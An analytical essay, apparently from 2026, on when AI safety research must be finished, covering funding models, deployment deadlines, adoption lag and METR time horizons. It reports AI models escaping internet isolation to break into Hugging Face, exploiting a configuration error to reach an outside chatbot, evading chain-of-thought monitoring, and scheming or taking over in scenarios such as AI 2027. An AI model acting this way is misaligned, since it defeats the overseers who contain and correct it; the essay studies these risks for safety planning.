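An extra $400 million therefore raises *U* by 1.5 percentage points. Between half and ten times the baseline, the results are close to a logarithmic curve in money, with *k* between 0.14 and 0.17. This curve is much gentler than the S-curve in research, presumably because returns to spending diminish steeply and the arrival date is very uncertain. Below a tenth of the baseline, the curve flattens because past research gives some chance of success even without new money.

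These results reflect conditions in 2022, and some of the wealth they assume turned out not to exist. The $4 billion comes from an estimate of $32.3 billion in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. More than half of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. Cook also wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each input, and sometimes no more. A more recent scenario model, *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from gross assets of $310.7 billion, but includes the caveat that usable funding depends on when donors can sell their shares and what they choose to support.

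### The fire alarm and the units of money

The model can include a *fire alarm*, a moment when funders learn exactly how far away AGI is and can spend some of their remaining money before it arrives. If the alarm comes six months before AGI and funders spend 10% of the money in that time, *U* is 36% higher than without an alarm. If it comes a year before and they spend 20%, *U* is 56% higher. From a baseline of 0.317, those gains would bring *U* to about 0.43 and 0.49. The alarm also raises the optimal rate of spending before it goes off.

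The economist Philip Trammell found a mistake in this part of the model. The value of spending after the alarm, compared with spending before it, depends on the units of money. Cook and Corlouer expect research to be harder to buy in an emergency, so they lower the exponent on spending, *η*, from 0.3 to 0.05. If spending is $400 million per year and is measured in millions, 400<sup>0.3</sup> is 6.0 and 400<sup>0.05</sup> is 1.35, so research after the alarm runs at less than a quarter of its normal pace. If the same spending is measured in billions, 0.4<sup>0.3</sup> is 0.76 and 0.4<sup>0.05</sup> is 0.96, so lowering *η* makes research about a quarter faster.

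Cook replied that the main results include no spending after an alarm, and that working in millions avoids the reversal. Both points are fair, but the size of the penalty still depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. If spending were measured in thousands of dollars, research after the alarm would run at a twenty-fifth of its normal pace. Cook planned to keep *η* the same and multiply the output by a constant instead, which would solve the problem, but he said in a later comment that he never computed the corrected results. The 36% and 56% are best read as a sign that warning time could be valuable, not as estimates of how valuable. Trammell thought the mistakes in the model as a whole were large enough to make its quantitative conclusions unreliable.

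### Research that other people do

In the simplified equations, research grows only when the funder pays for it. Cook and Corlouer expect this to be the model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. They suggest adding a term for outside research, or treating the funder's work as speeding up progress that would happen anyway. They guess that a little outside research would not change the answer, while a lot would make the funder's schedule irrelevant.

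Whether the second half of that guess holds depends on the curve. On a logarithmic curve, if outsiders double the total amount of research, an extra unit is worth half as much. On an S-curve, their work can make an extra unit far more valuable. In the first table, the gain from ten more researcher-years is nearly 30 times as large when the total is 900 as when it is 500. The funder stops mattering only when outsiders bring the total well past the requirement.

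Trammell also objects that other funders and AI developers may change their own spending in response to a funder who controls only part of the safety budget. That funder is then in a strategic game, rather than the optimisation problem of finding the best schedule when one funder controls the entire budget and nobody else reacts. Cook thought a single actor was a good enough approximation, since people worried about AI risk share a goal and their work probably doesn't change much of what AI companies do.

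That defence looks weaker now that AI companies have stronger commercial reasons to do safety research. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that a company funds such research until another dollar would earn more in capabilities. If outsiders supply something the company would have paid for, the company can spend less on it. If companies offset a fraction *c* of outside work in this way, the gain from an extra unit falls from *k*/*x* to (1 − *c*)*k*/*x*. According to the post, *c* is close to 1 for commercially useful work but should be much lower for ambitious alignment research that no company needs for its products.

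The value of saving money to give later also depends on other donors. William MacAskill, a philosopher who thinks large donors should mostly invest for now, expects very high returns from AI investments. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, objects that future donors hold the same investments. Someone who gives $1 billion today might supply half of a year's philanthropic funding. If that money grows tenfold, and $100 billion per year of other people's giving also grows tenfold, the donor has $10 billion in a trillion-dollar pool. Under *k*/*x*, a tenfold gain in money is worth little if *x* has grown much more.

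The models also assume that nobody's spending affects when AGI arrives. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) drops this assumption for computing power inside an AI company. In its model, each capability level also has a work requirement, and arrives once the company has accumulated enough research capacity. Moving computing power from capability research to safety can therefore both increase *x* and postpone the deadline. The delay is limited because the supply of computing power keeps growing. In the paper's scenario, halving capability research delays the final level by 4.1 months.

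### Labour cannot wait

Much of the advice drawn from both spending models depends on the fact that unspent money can earn interest. Labour can't be saved like this, because a month a researcher takes off is lost, and working now doesn't use up any of next year's months. So if safety needs a fixed amount of research, there is no case for holding labour back. A person's choice is between doing research directly and building capacity, for instance by training or recruiting.

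Building research capacity takes time to increase total output. If a year of training makes someone 25% more productive, they need four years of work afterwards to make up for the year they lost. If AGI arrives less than five years after the training starts, they will have produced less in total than if they had skipped the training.

Dickens tried treating capacity-building as an investment. He supposed that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, that capacity-building returned 20% per year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. Under the best schedule, the field only built capacity until 2050 and then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. A field with 1% of the required labour would probably fail if AGI arrived early, whatever it did, so it would lose little by delaying research until 2050, even though AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by then. Dickens wasn't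 sure that he had modelled labour correctly, and the result is weak guidance for an individual researcher.

Cook and Corlouer's second model has a similar trade-off. A community has a stock of resources that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and can use it up to produce work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. It should use up 5–10% of the stock per year with a 2030 median, but no more than about 3% per year at first with a 2040 or 2050 median.

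Money saved for later is useful only if it can buy labour then. *We need unhobbled donors* doubts that it can, because new researchers need time to learn the field and organisations need years to earn trust. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue instead that AI systems that can replace human workers would remove the hiring bottleneck, so philanthropists should save most of their money until those systems arrive. MacAskill worries, though, that giving money away well may depend on learning step by step from real-world experience, which extra thinking can't speed up. In a draft, he suggested that a large donor spend about 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Carol N argues for 30–50%, partly because building organisations and gaining practice take calendar time.

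A unit of research may also be worth more at some dates than at others. The model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) has no fixed research requirement. Risk falls at a moderate rate while researchers study earlier systems, then very quickly for some weeks or months once they can study the real system. Progress stays fast for around a year and then slows. In this model, a month of work just after the system exists would be worth many months of work before it, provided that developers wait that long before deploying it.

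In Gan's model of continuing hazard, knowledge gained early protects people for longer, so postponing a period of learning is better only if stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge would also have faded. With a single deadline, early knowledge doesn't have this advantage, and either condition is enough to favour later work. But this argument is about when to use a limited resource, such as a pause or a sum of money, whereas a researcher who is free this month can't save that time for later.

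## Which moment is the deadline

The deadline in the shortfall formula could be the date of any of several events. In the order they might happen, a model could cross a danger threshold in its developer's safety rules, go into use inside the company, take over all of the company's AI research, be given responsibility for safety, be released to the public, and become able to seize power. These events could be years apart. The deadline depends on the safety technique, so a filter against weapons instructions has a different deadline from a method for aligning an automated researcher.

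### Capability thresholds

Some AI companies publish safety frameworks, in which they name dangerous capabilities and promise safeguards for models that have them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

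A company that crosses such a threshold without the technique has to stop or break its promise, but the technique is still useful when it arrives. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI lost some weeks of training because its safeguards were late, which is far less serious than a catastrophe.

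Thresholds can also mark when an existing technique stops working. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade many kinds of tests, and can evade monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Monitoring can't reliably rule out that a Tier 3 model is escaping human control. Safety methods that depend on reading the chain of thought therefore lose much of their value around Tier 2, and their replacements need to be ready by then.

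Companies also rewrite these rules often. Anthropic put three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework. A team that spends a year on a technique can't assume the same rules will apply when it finishes.

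### Use inside the company

A model can do harm before any customer has used it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, warns that internal use could already pose unacceptable risks and that merely storing a powerful model exposes it to theft. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI research model got past controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

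OpenAI tightened its procedures after that incident and described them in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company divides a model's life into three stages and reviews the model and its safeguards before each move to the next. The table is based on *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
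|---|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | Alignment, and how easily people can monitor the model |
| Staff use | Outside isolation, with access to the internet, staff messages and source code | Alignment, automated filters and monitoring | More safety tests, including outside tests for the most capable models |
| Public release | With customers | Alignment, automated filters and later investigation | |

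Different techniques have different deadlines in this sequence. Isolation has to work by the time training starts, because OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm at that stage. Alignment methods have to work by the time staff use the model, when its actions can affect the company's own systems. Filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons have the same deadline, because OpenAI uses the same filters for the staff and public versions. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier checkpoint, calling for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

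The company decides almost entirely on its own whether to let staff use a model. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision and the board committee oversees it, but outsiders see little of it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally.

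Developers can sometimes still apply a technique after staff have started using the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model that had misbehaved, added safeguards, and then restored limited access. OpenAI made a similar repair at the research stage. On 20 September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, a model in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the job about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

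Both repairs were possible because people noticed the problem and the model could not stop them from fixing it. They are weak evidence about a model that could hide its behaviour or do irreversible damage from inside the company. For techniques meant to guard against such a model, the real deadline may well be when staff start using it.

Some people want to postpone this moment by law. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers wait at least 10 days, and perhaps eventually 90, before using a new version of a model for anything except safety testing. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton, 2026) proposes limiting companies to publicly released models in their own research. A ten-day wait does as much good as finishing the research ten days sooner if developers can add the resulting technique to a finished model. It does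 less good if the technique has to be part of the training.

### Automated research and the handoff to AI

*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) argues that the decisive event is a company's internal use of a model that fully automates AI research, because a misaligned model in that position can build a successor with the goals it prefers. The post illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to the successor. Humanity dies only in 2030, but according to the post, people would have to intervene before December 2027. Treating the visible catastrophe as the deadline would therefore give credit for two more years of research that could no longer help.

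By the time research is fully automated, a safety technique must make it unlikely that the AIs doing it are secretly working towards goals of their own. A company can reach this point gradually, without any single decision, by giving its models more and more of the work. A technique that arrives later might still help if staff could stop the models, check what they had built and retrain them, but that gets harder as the models do more of the work that staff would need to check.

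Handing over safety work is a further step. The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, a 2026 draft plan that researcher Ryan Greenblatt helped write, describes a handoff in which AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions. By then, the systems must be aligned, wise and competent enough to make each generation of successors better in those respects. Supervised automated research requires much less. A company can get useful work from a model it doesn't trust as long as people can check the results and contain the model, but after the handoff there may be nobody who can do either.

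In the roadmap, the leading company chooses when to hand control to AI systems. After that, people could apply a new alignment technique only with those systems' cooperation. If the systems are trustworthy, they can finish the research themselves, and if they aren't, they have little reason to accept a technique that would change their goals. The handoff is therefore close to a true deadline for alignment techniques. According to the roadmap, however, companies probably won't treat it as one. They will more likely keep increasing capabilities until people are too slow to follow what is happening, so that control passes to the AI systems without a deliberate decision.

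### Public release and the point of takeover

Release is the moment outsiders can most easily see and influence. The company normally decides when to release a model, but governments can intervene. *Beware delaying public deployment* cites US restrictions on the release of two models in 2026, and a California law that requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before releasing a frontier model.

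A technique against misuse has to withstand many users by the time the model is released, and some of them will try to defeat it. Whether a late technique still helps depends on how the company distributes the model. If customers use it through the company's own servers, the company can add a filter a week after release. If anyone can download the model, people will keep unprotected copies, so release is a much stricter deadline.

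For loss of control, release is probably too late a deadline. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives several reasons why people might fail to hold back a misaligned superhuman system. The system could appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it, or escape, and competition would push the company to release something so useful. The author tentatively concludes that developers shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use, because a secret gap between internal and public models leaves society less prepared. These arguments are reasoning about future systems. No developer has faced this situation, and a company might manage to keep a dangerous model off the market.

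The last candidate is the point at which a misaligned system could take over if it tried. Nobody chooses this moment, and a technique that needs human control of the system is by definition too late once it has passed. Its date depends on the system's access as well as its capability. Taking over from inside a company requires more capability than taking over after a public release, so a company could move a model past this point just by releasing it.

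For most alignment techniques, the most sensible working deadline is the start of fully automated research. By any later deadline, a misaligned system may already have determined the outcome. An earlier deadline is usually unnecessary because a company can still stop and repair the model at that point. The main exception is containment techniques, which developers need from the first training run that could produce a dangerous model.

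### How much time political will allows

A company or government can choose to wait before it passes one of these points. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by how much political will there is for waiting. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and provides about ten years for safety work while AI develops slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company has only its lead of two to nine months over competitors. In Plan D, the company's leaders have little interest in slowing down, so a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power and almost no extra time.

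Suppose that a technique would on average arrive 2 years late under Plan D, with a spread of 3 years, and that the plans differ only in how far they postpone the deadline. The shortfall formula then gives these illustrative results:

| Plan | Extra time assumed | Chance that the technique is late | Gain from one month of faster research (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | none | 75% | 0.89 |
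| C | 6 months | 69% | 0.98 |
| B | 2 years | 50% | 1.11 |
| A | 10 years | 0.4% | 0.03 |

The six months of Plan C prevent few techniques from being late, but they make each month of faster research slightly more valuable. Under Plan A, the technique is almost certain to be ready, so a month of faster research hardly matters. But if the technique would be 12 years late under Plan D, a month would be worth most under Plan A.

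Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D, and 75% under Plan E, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The difference between A and D is 38 percentage points, or about 0.3 points for each of the 120 months that Plan A provides. This monthly figure doesn't isolate the effect of time, because Plan A also includes far more investment in safety and much better cooperation.

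The AI 2040 roadmap covers Plan C in more detail and with a wider range of times, assuming that competitors would overtake the leading company within 1 to 12 months. It assumes the leader is responsible enough to make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but still inclined to go ahead despite a large risk. Even so, the roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the plan's most likely outcome, and says that real companies will probably behave less reasonably than this one.

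They also say the company should use its lead only once its models are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work. At that point it stops increasing their capabilities and tries to make them trustworthy enough for the handoff. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, calls this burning the lead, and explains that waiting until the last moment lets researchers work with the most advanced AI available. The company can't burn the whole lead, because the AI systems need some of it after the handoff to build their successors safely. With a six-month lead, people therefore have less than six months for any technique they must finish during the pause.

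The leading company may be able to slow down early without losing any of its lead in one case, when competitors progress mainly by stealing its models and methods. They will then slow down when it does. One suggestion is that the leader might move only as fast as its competitors could on their own, and gain time throughout.

The roadmap gives techniques for controlling untrusted models an earlier deadline than techniques for the handoff. It treats scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, as a serious concern from about the point where AI triples the productivity of labour in AI research, so control techniques should be working by then. Methods for deciding whether a model is fit for the handoff can wait until the pause, if the company does pause.

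### The adoption lag

All of these dates refer to techniques in use. To find the date by which the research must be finished, subtract the time a developer needs to scale the technique up to its largest models, integrate it into its systems and test the result:

$$\text{research deadline} = D - (\text{scaling up} + \text{integration} + \text{testing})$$

If the technique changes how a model learns, the developer must also subtract the length of a training run.

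Testing is the only one of these steps with much public information. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists how long outside evaluators had with new models before release. An AI model compiled the list, and a person spot-checked it. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three weeks evaluating it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations of serious risks.

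A developer that keeps tests short may lose useful evidence. Apollo Research also received early access to Claude Opus 4.6, but it gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. The three days that evaluators got may therefore have been less than they needed. These periods also cover only the testing of a finished model, and a developer has to try a new technique on several smaller models first.

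Suppose that on 1 October 2028 a company will start using a model that can automate all of its AI research. One team is working on a new training method and another on an external monitor for the model. Only the training method has to be ready before the training run. The durations are guesses, except for the four weeks of testing.

| Step, in reverse order | Time needed | Latest start for the training method | Latest start for the monitor |
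|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the finished model | 4 weeks | 3 September | 3 September |
| Training run | 3 months | 3 June | not needed |
| Integration | 1 month | 3 May | 3 August |
| Scaling up | 2 months | 3 March | 3 June |

If both teams expect to finish their research on 1 May, the monitor is about a month early and the training method two months late, even though each team seems to have five months to spare. Finishing the research on the training method by 1 April would still be too late; it would have to be done by 1 March. The team could also make up the two months by shortening the later steps, for instance by trying the method on large models while still improving it.

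An adoption lag of seven months is also longer than many of the leads in Plan C. If a company stops with a six-month lead and someone completes the training method that day, the usual process will put it to use a month too late. The monitor, which needs about four months, could be in use in time. The company might hurry, and AI systems might do much of the integration, but a training run and a proper test still take time. If the company has no interest in adopting a technique, a longer lead will not help.

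### When nobody can say that the moment has come

One objection is that these moments are too vague to plan around, and that people may recognise them only in hindsight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* supports this objection. It says that OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by a holistic judgment of all the evidence, and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Astra was announced as possibly at the Critical threshold and then, two weeks later, as having reached it, but it may have had the capability before either announcement. Full automation of research and the handoff are even less distinct, since a company can pass through both gradually.

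As a precaution against this uncertainty, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. For a research team, this rule makes the deadline earlier by setting it at the first date when the dangerous capability is plausible, which is safer but may be long before the capability arrives.

However vague the moment is, planners need an estimate of when alignment must be solved. Without one, they can't choose between projects that take one year and projects that take ten.

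The effect of a vague deadline also depends on how vague it is. If historians would disagree by six months about when AI research became fully automated, the value of a month of faster research would hardly change, because the spread of the shortfall is already several years. Choosing the wrong event as the deadline can cause a much larger error. Suppose that a technique will on average arrive 2 years after the public release of a dangerous model, again with a spread of 3 years, but that the real deadline is the start of automated research 2 years before the release. The mean shortfall is then 4 years, and a month is worth 0.46 percentage points, about half of the 0.89 calculated using the release as the deadline.

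## Measuring a speed-up in calendar time or in AI progress

If the deadline is a fixed capability level, such as the point where AI systems can do all of a company's AI research, it comes sooner when AI progress speeds up. It can therefore help to measure time by how far AI advances, which is called *capability-progress time*. A month in which AI advances twice as far as usual counts as two ordinary months.

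### What a time horizon measures

The most widely used unit is a doubling of METR's *time horizon*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. Models mostly succeed at tasks that take people minutes and fail at tasks that take people days. METR fits a curve to the results, and the time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and that the model is usually several times faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear success criteria, and were new to the people METR timed.

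METR found in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A three-month lead is therefore 0.43 of a doubling (3/7) at the old pace and 0.83 (3/3.6) at the new one.

The arithmetic is right, but seven months is an average over six years, so the comparison exaggerates how much has changed recently. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may already have fallen to four months in 2024, and at that pace a three-month lead was worth 0.75 of a doubling. The new figure of 3.6 months looks about right. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. That is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every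 4.2 months. Because the tasks changed, these results are too imprecise to distinguish 3.6 months from 4.2, but at seven months per doubling the horizon would be only about seven hours.

Doublings of AI's time horizon are an imperfect unit of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but one plausible error in the estimates of how long tasks take people could shift the horizons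 by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current pace, that would move the date when AI reaches a given horizon by more than four months.

A larger worry is that progress on these tasks may not match progress on the capability that sets the deadline. Epoch AI, a research group, found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warns that other tasks may not have sped up as much. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's trend with data from real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected time horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the current pace. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

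Some evidence from inside a company suggests that progress has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities, as measured by an internal index, had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

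### From doublings to dates

If capabilities double every *T* months, a period of *t* months contains *t*/*T* doublings. If the pace changes over time, the number of doublings between dates *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> is

$$\int_{t_1}^{t_2} \frac{dt}{T(t)}$$

If the dangerous capability level is ten doublings away, the deadline is 70 months away at seven months per doubling and 36 months away at 3.6 months per doubling. Whether a safety technique is ready in time then depends on whether the work behind it also speeds up.

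Some of that work depends on calendar time. People need time to think of ideas and understand each other's results, some experiments have to run for a long time, and boards and governments meet on their own schedules. Testing an AI model also takes longer than the computing alone. According to METR, the roughly 1,000 runs behind one time-horizon estimate should take about a day, but the process usually takes at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks and people have to check the results for cheating.

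Other work depends on how capable AI systems are. Better systems can do more of the research, and some experiments only make sense on a model capable enough to show the problem. For example, researchers can't study how a model hides its intentions from skilled investigators until a model can hide them.

The table compares three hypothetical techniques. The second needs 15 months of human work, which can't start until a realistic test subject exists, after seven doublings.

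| What the technique needs | Doubling every 7 months (deadline: month 70) | Doubling every 3.6 months (deadline: month 36) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 months of human work | Month 60, 10 months early | Month 60, 24 months late |
| 7 doublings, then 15 months of human work | Month 64, 6 months early | Month 40, 4 months late |
| AI systems 9 doublings ahead of today's | Month 63, 7 months early | Month 32, nearly 4 months early |

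Faster AI progress can't make the third technique late, because the technique and the deadline both move with AI progress. The first technique would have been ready well before the deadline, but faster progress makes it arrive long after.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers at Anthropic would have to work about ten times as fast for AI to double the pace of progress there, because their ideas still need computing power for experiments and each new improvement is harder to find than the last. The tenfold figure is very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. Safety research that depends on experiments would presumably also speed up by much less than its labour does. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as evidence against the view that a shortage of computing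 power already prevents extra labour from helping much, but still thinks such a bottleneck could appear later. The doubling time could therefore get shorter or longer before the deadline, and anyone who plans in calendar time has to forecast it.

Faster AI progress can also raise or lower the value of a speed-up. Suppose the dangerous level is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten doublings, and a safety technique will be ready in 30 months. At the slower pace, the technique has a 57% chance of being ready in time, and getting it three months sooner adds 4.3 percentage points. At the faster pace, the chance is only 17%, but getting it three months sooner adds 8.3 points. If the technique will take 60 months, a three-month speed-up adds 4.3 points at the slower pace and nothing at the faster one, because AI will certainly have reached the dangerous level by then.

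### Where the safety tax is highest

These examples treat the amount of safety work needed as fixed, but it may depend on how capable AI has become. The *safety tax* is the effort a developer must spend to make a system safe, beyond the effort of making it capable. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that this tax rises and then falls as AI advances, peaking when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

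On this view, the tax is fairly low for the first AGI, because a system about as capable as people would struggle to build an independent base of power or to steer a company watching for such attempts. It is also low for mature superintelligence, because by then earlier systems will have worked out much of the theory of building safe minds. The tax is higher in between, when systems are already dangerous but the theory is still incomplete. This is also when automated capability research is most likely to outrun automated safety research, since progress in capabilities is easier to measure.

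If he is right, extra time is most useful around the peak, and people should prepare now for the political decision to slow down there. Work on the first AGI still matters because it brings the first appreciable risk, and nobody can fix that period later. But the peak comes after the start of fully automated research, which the last section treated as the working deadline for alignment. If misaligned systems could determine the outcome from that point on, people would have to take most of the extra time just before the peak, while they can still stop the systems.

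Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in this picture, and it rests on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet. The falling part of the curve is the easiest to doubt because it assumes that very advanced systems will be good at questions nobody can test directly, such as which way of building a mind is safe. One reader gave superintelligence only a 30 or 40% chance of being philosophically competent by default, even if its developers had succeeded in making it try to do what they want. Without that competence, the tax might stay high.

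The timing of extra time matters for a second reason, which applies even if the tax is constant. In the faster column of the table, a five-month pause would let the technique that is four months late be ready in time, but only if the pause came after the seventh doubling. The researchers would then have their test subject and could keep working while capabilities stood still. An earlier pause would delay the test subject and the deadline equally, so the technique would still be four months late. A technique that needs only human work benefits from a pause at any time before the deadline.

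### Safety research that also speeds up AI

Some safety research makes AI more capable or more profitable, which brings the deadline closer. If a project brings a technique forward by *a* months and the deadline by *b* months, the new shortfall is

$$(S - a) - (D - b) = G - (a - b)$$

If a project brings a technique forward by *a* and the deadline forward by *b*, its *net lead* is *a* − *b*, and the technique gains time relative to the deadline only if this is positive. A project with a positive net lead can still do harm, because an earlier deadline affects every technique. Suppose a project brings one of six techniques forward by three months and the deadline forward by one month. That technique gains two months relative to the deadline, but the other five each lose one. If all six are equally valuable, equally close to the deadline and independent of each other, the project has done more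 harm than good.

The best-known dispute about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the model for giving the kind people prefer. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method at OpenAI, later defended the work against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. He argued that researchers needed a basic working method before they could study harder problems, such as how to supervise a model on tasks that people can't judge. He thought the work had only a modest effect on the pace of AI, because it was a natural next step that others would have taken. He also argued that holding it back would have left people underestimating their models for longer, with a more abrupt jump when they found out what the models could do.

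Critics pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with this method and which set off a huge rise in investment. Christiano replied that training on examples of good conversations would have produced nearly the same result, and that the chat format and easy public access mattered more than the training method.

If others would have developed the method anyway, as he argues, *b* is small, but so is *a*, at least for the method itself. The case for the work then depends mostly on the harder research it let people start earlier. His point about the abrupt jump is stronger. If a capability gain today only uses up progress that would otherwise have come in a burst later, the deadline moves by less than the immediate gain suggests. But nobody knows how much of the investment after ChatGPT would have come a year or two later anyway, and that matters more for *b* than the technical details of the training.

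Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, argues that units of alignment progress aren't interchangeable. He therefore rejects the claim, which researchers sometimes make, that their work is good on balance because it produces, say, two units of alignment progress for each unit of capability progress. In his simplified example, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, and a project completes all 900 parallel person-years but brings AGI two years closer, only 24 years remain, which is too little time to finish the 25-year pieces.

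Here, *a* is zero for the slowest component, however much the project helps the rest. Soares expects theoretical work to be slow in this way, and he expects studies of how current models behave to be easier to divide among many people. He accepts that some theoretical projects might also advance capabilities, but he feels much more positive about those, partly because they advance the slow part as well.

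His argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, but it does require some slow component to take about as long as the time left. Several people who replied to him doubted this, because if practical alignment methods are good enough for the next generation of AI, that generation could help align the one after, and no 25-year piece of work would be necessary. Others noted that researchers may not know which work is slow until they have done some of the fast kind. AI assistance might also shorten the slow work. At Cotra's tenfold pace, 25 years of thought would take two and a half years, but that pace comes from research on making AI more capable, where it is easier to see what works. Counting units of research is still unreliable, so anyone who defends a project that speeds up AI has to say which unfinished piece of safety work is furthest behind and what the project does for it.

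### What OpenAI's pause added

When a company pauses AI development, time measured by its capability progress stops while calendar time continues. After the chatbot incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation for eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, or about a tenth of the doubling time at the current pace.

A pause of length *p* moves the deadline back by some fraction *s* of its length. If safety research continues at a fraction *e* of its usual pace in the meantime, the technique is also late by (1 − *e*)*p*. The net lead is then

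$$p\,\bigl[s - (1 - e)\bigr]$$

If the deadline moves by the full eleven days of the pause and safety research continues at its usual pace, the technique gains eleven days. With a shortfall density of 0.1 per year, that raises its chance of being ready in time by 0.3 percentage points. If the deadline moves by only half the pause and safety research drops to 40% of its usual pace, the technique loses about a day.

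The value of *e* depended on the type of research. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, reports that the halt also covered running the newest model with tools, while ChatGPT and other public products continued. Engineers could therefore work on isolation, and people could think, write and study older models, but anyone whose experiment needed the newest model had to wait.

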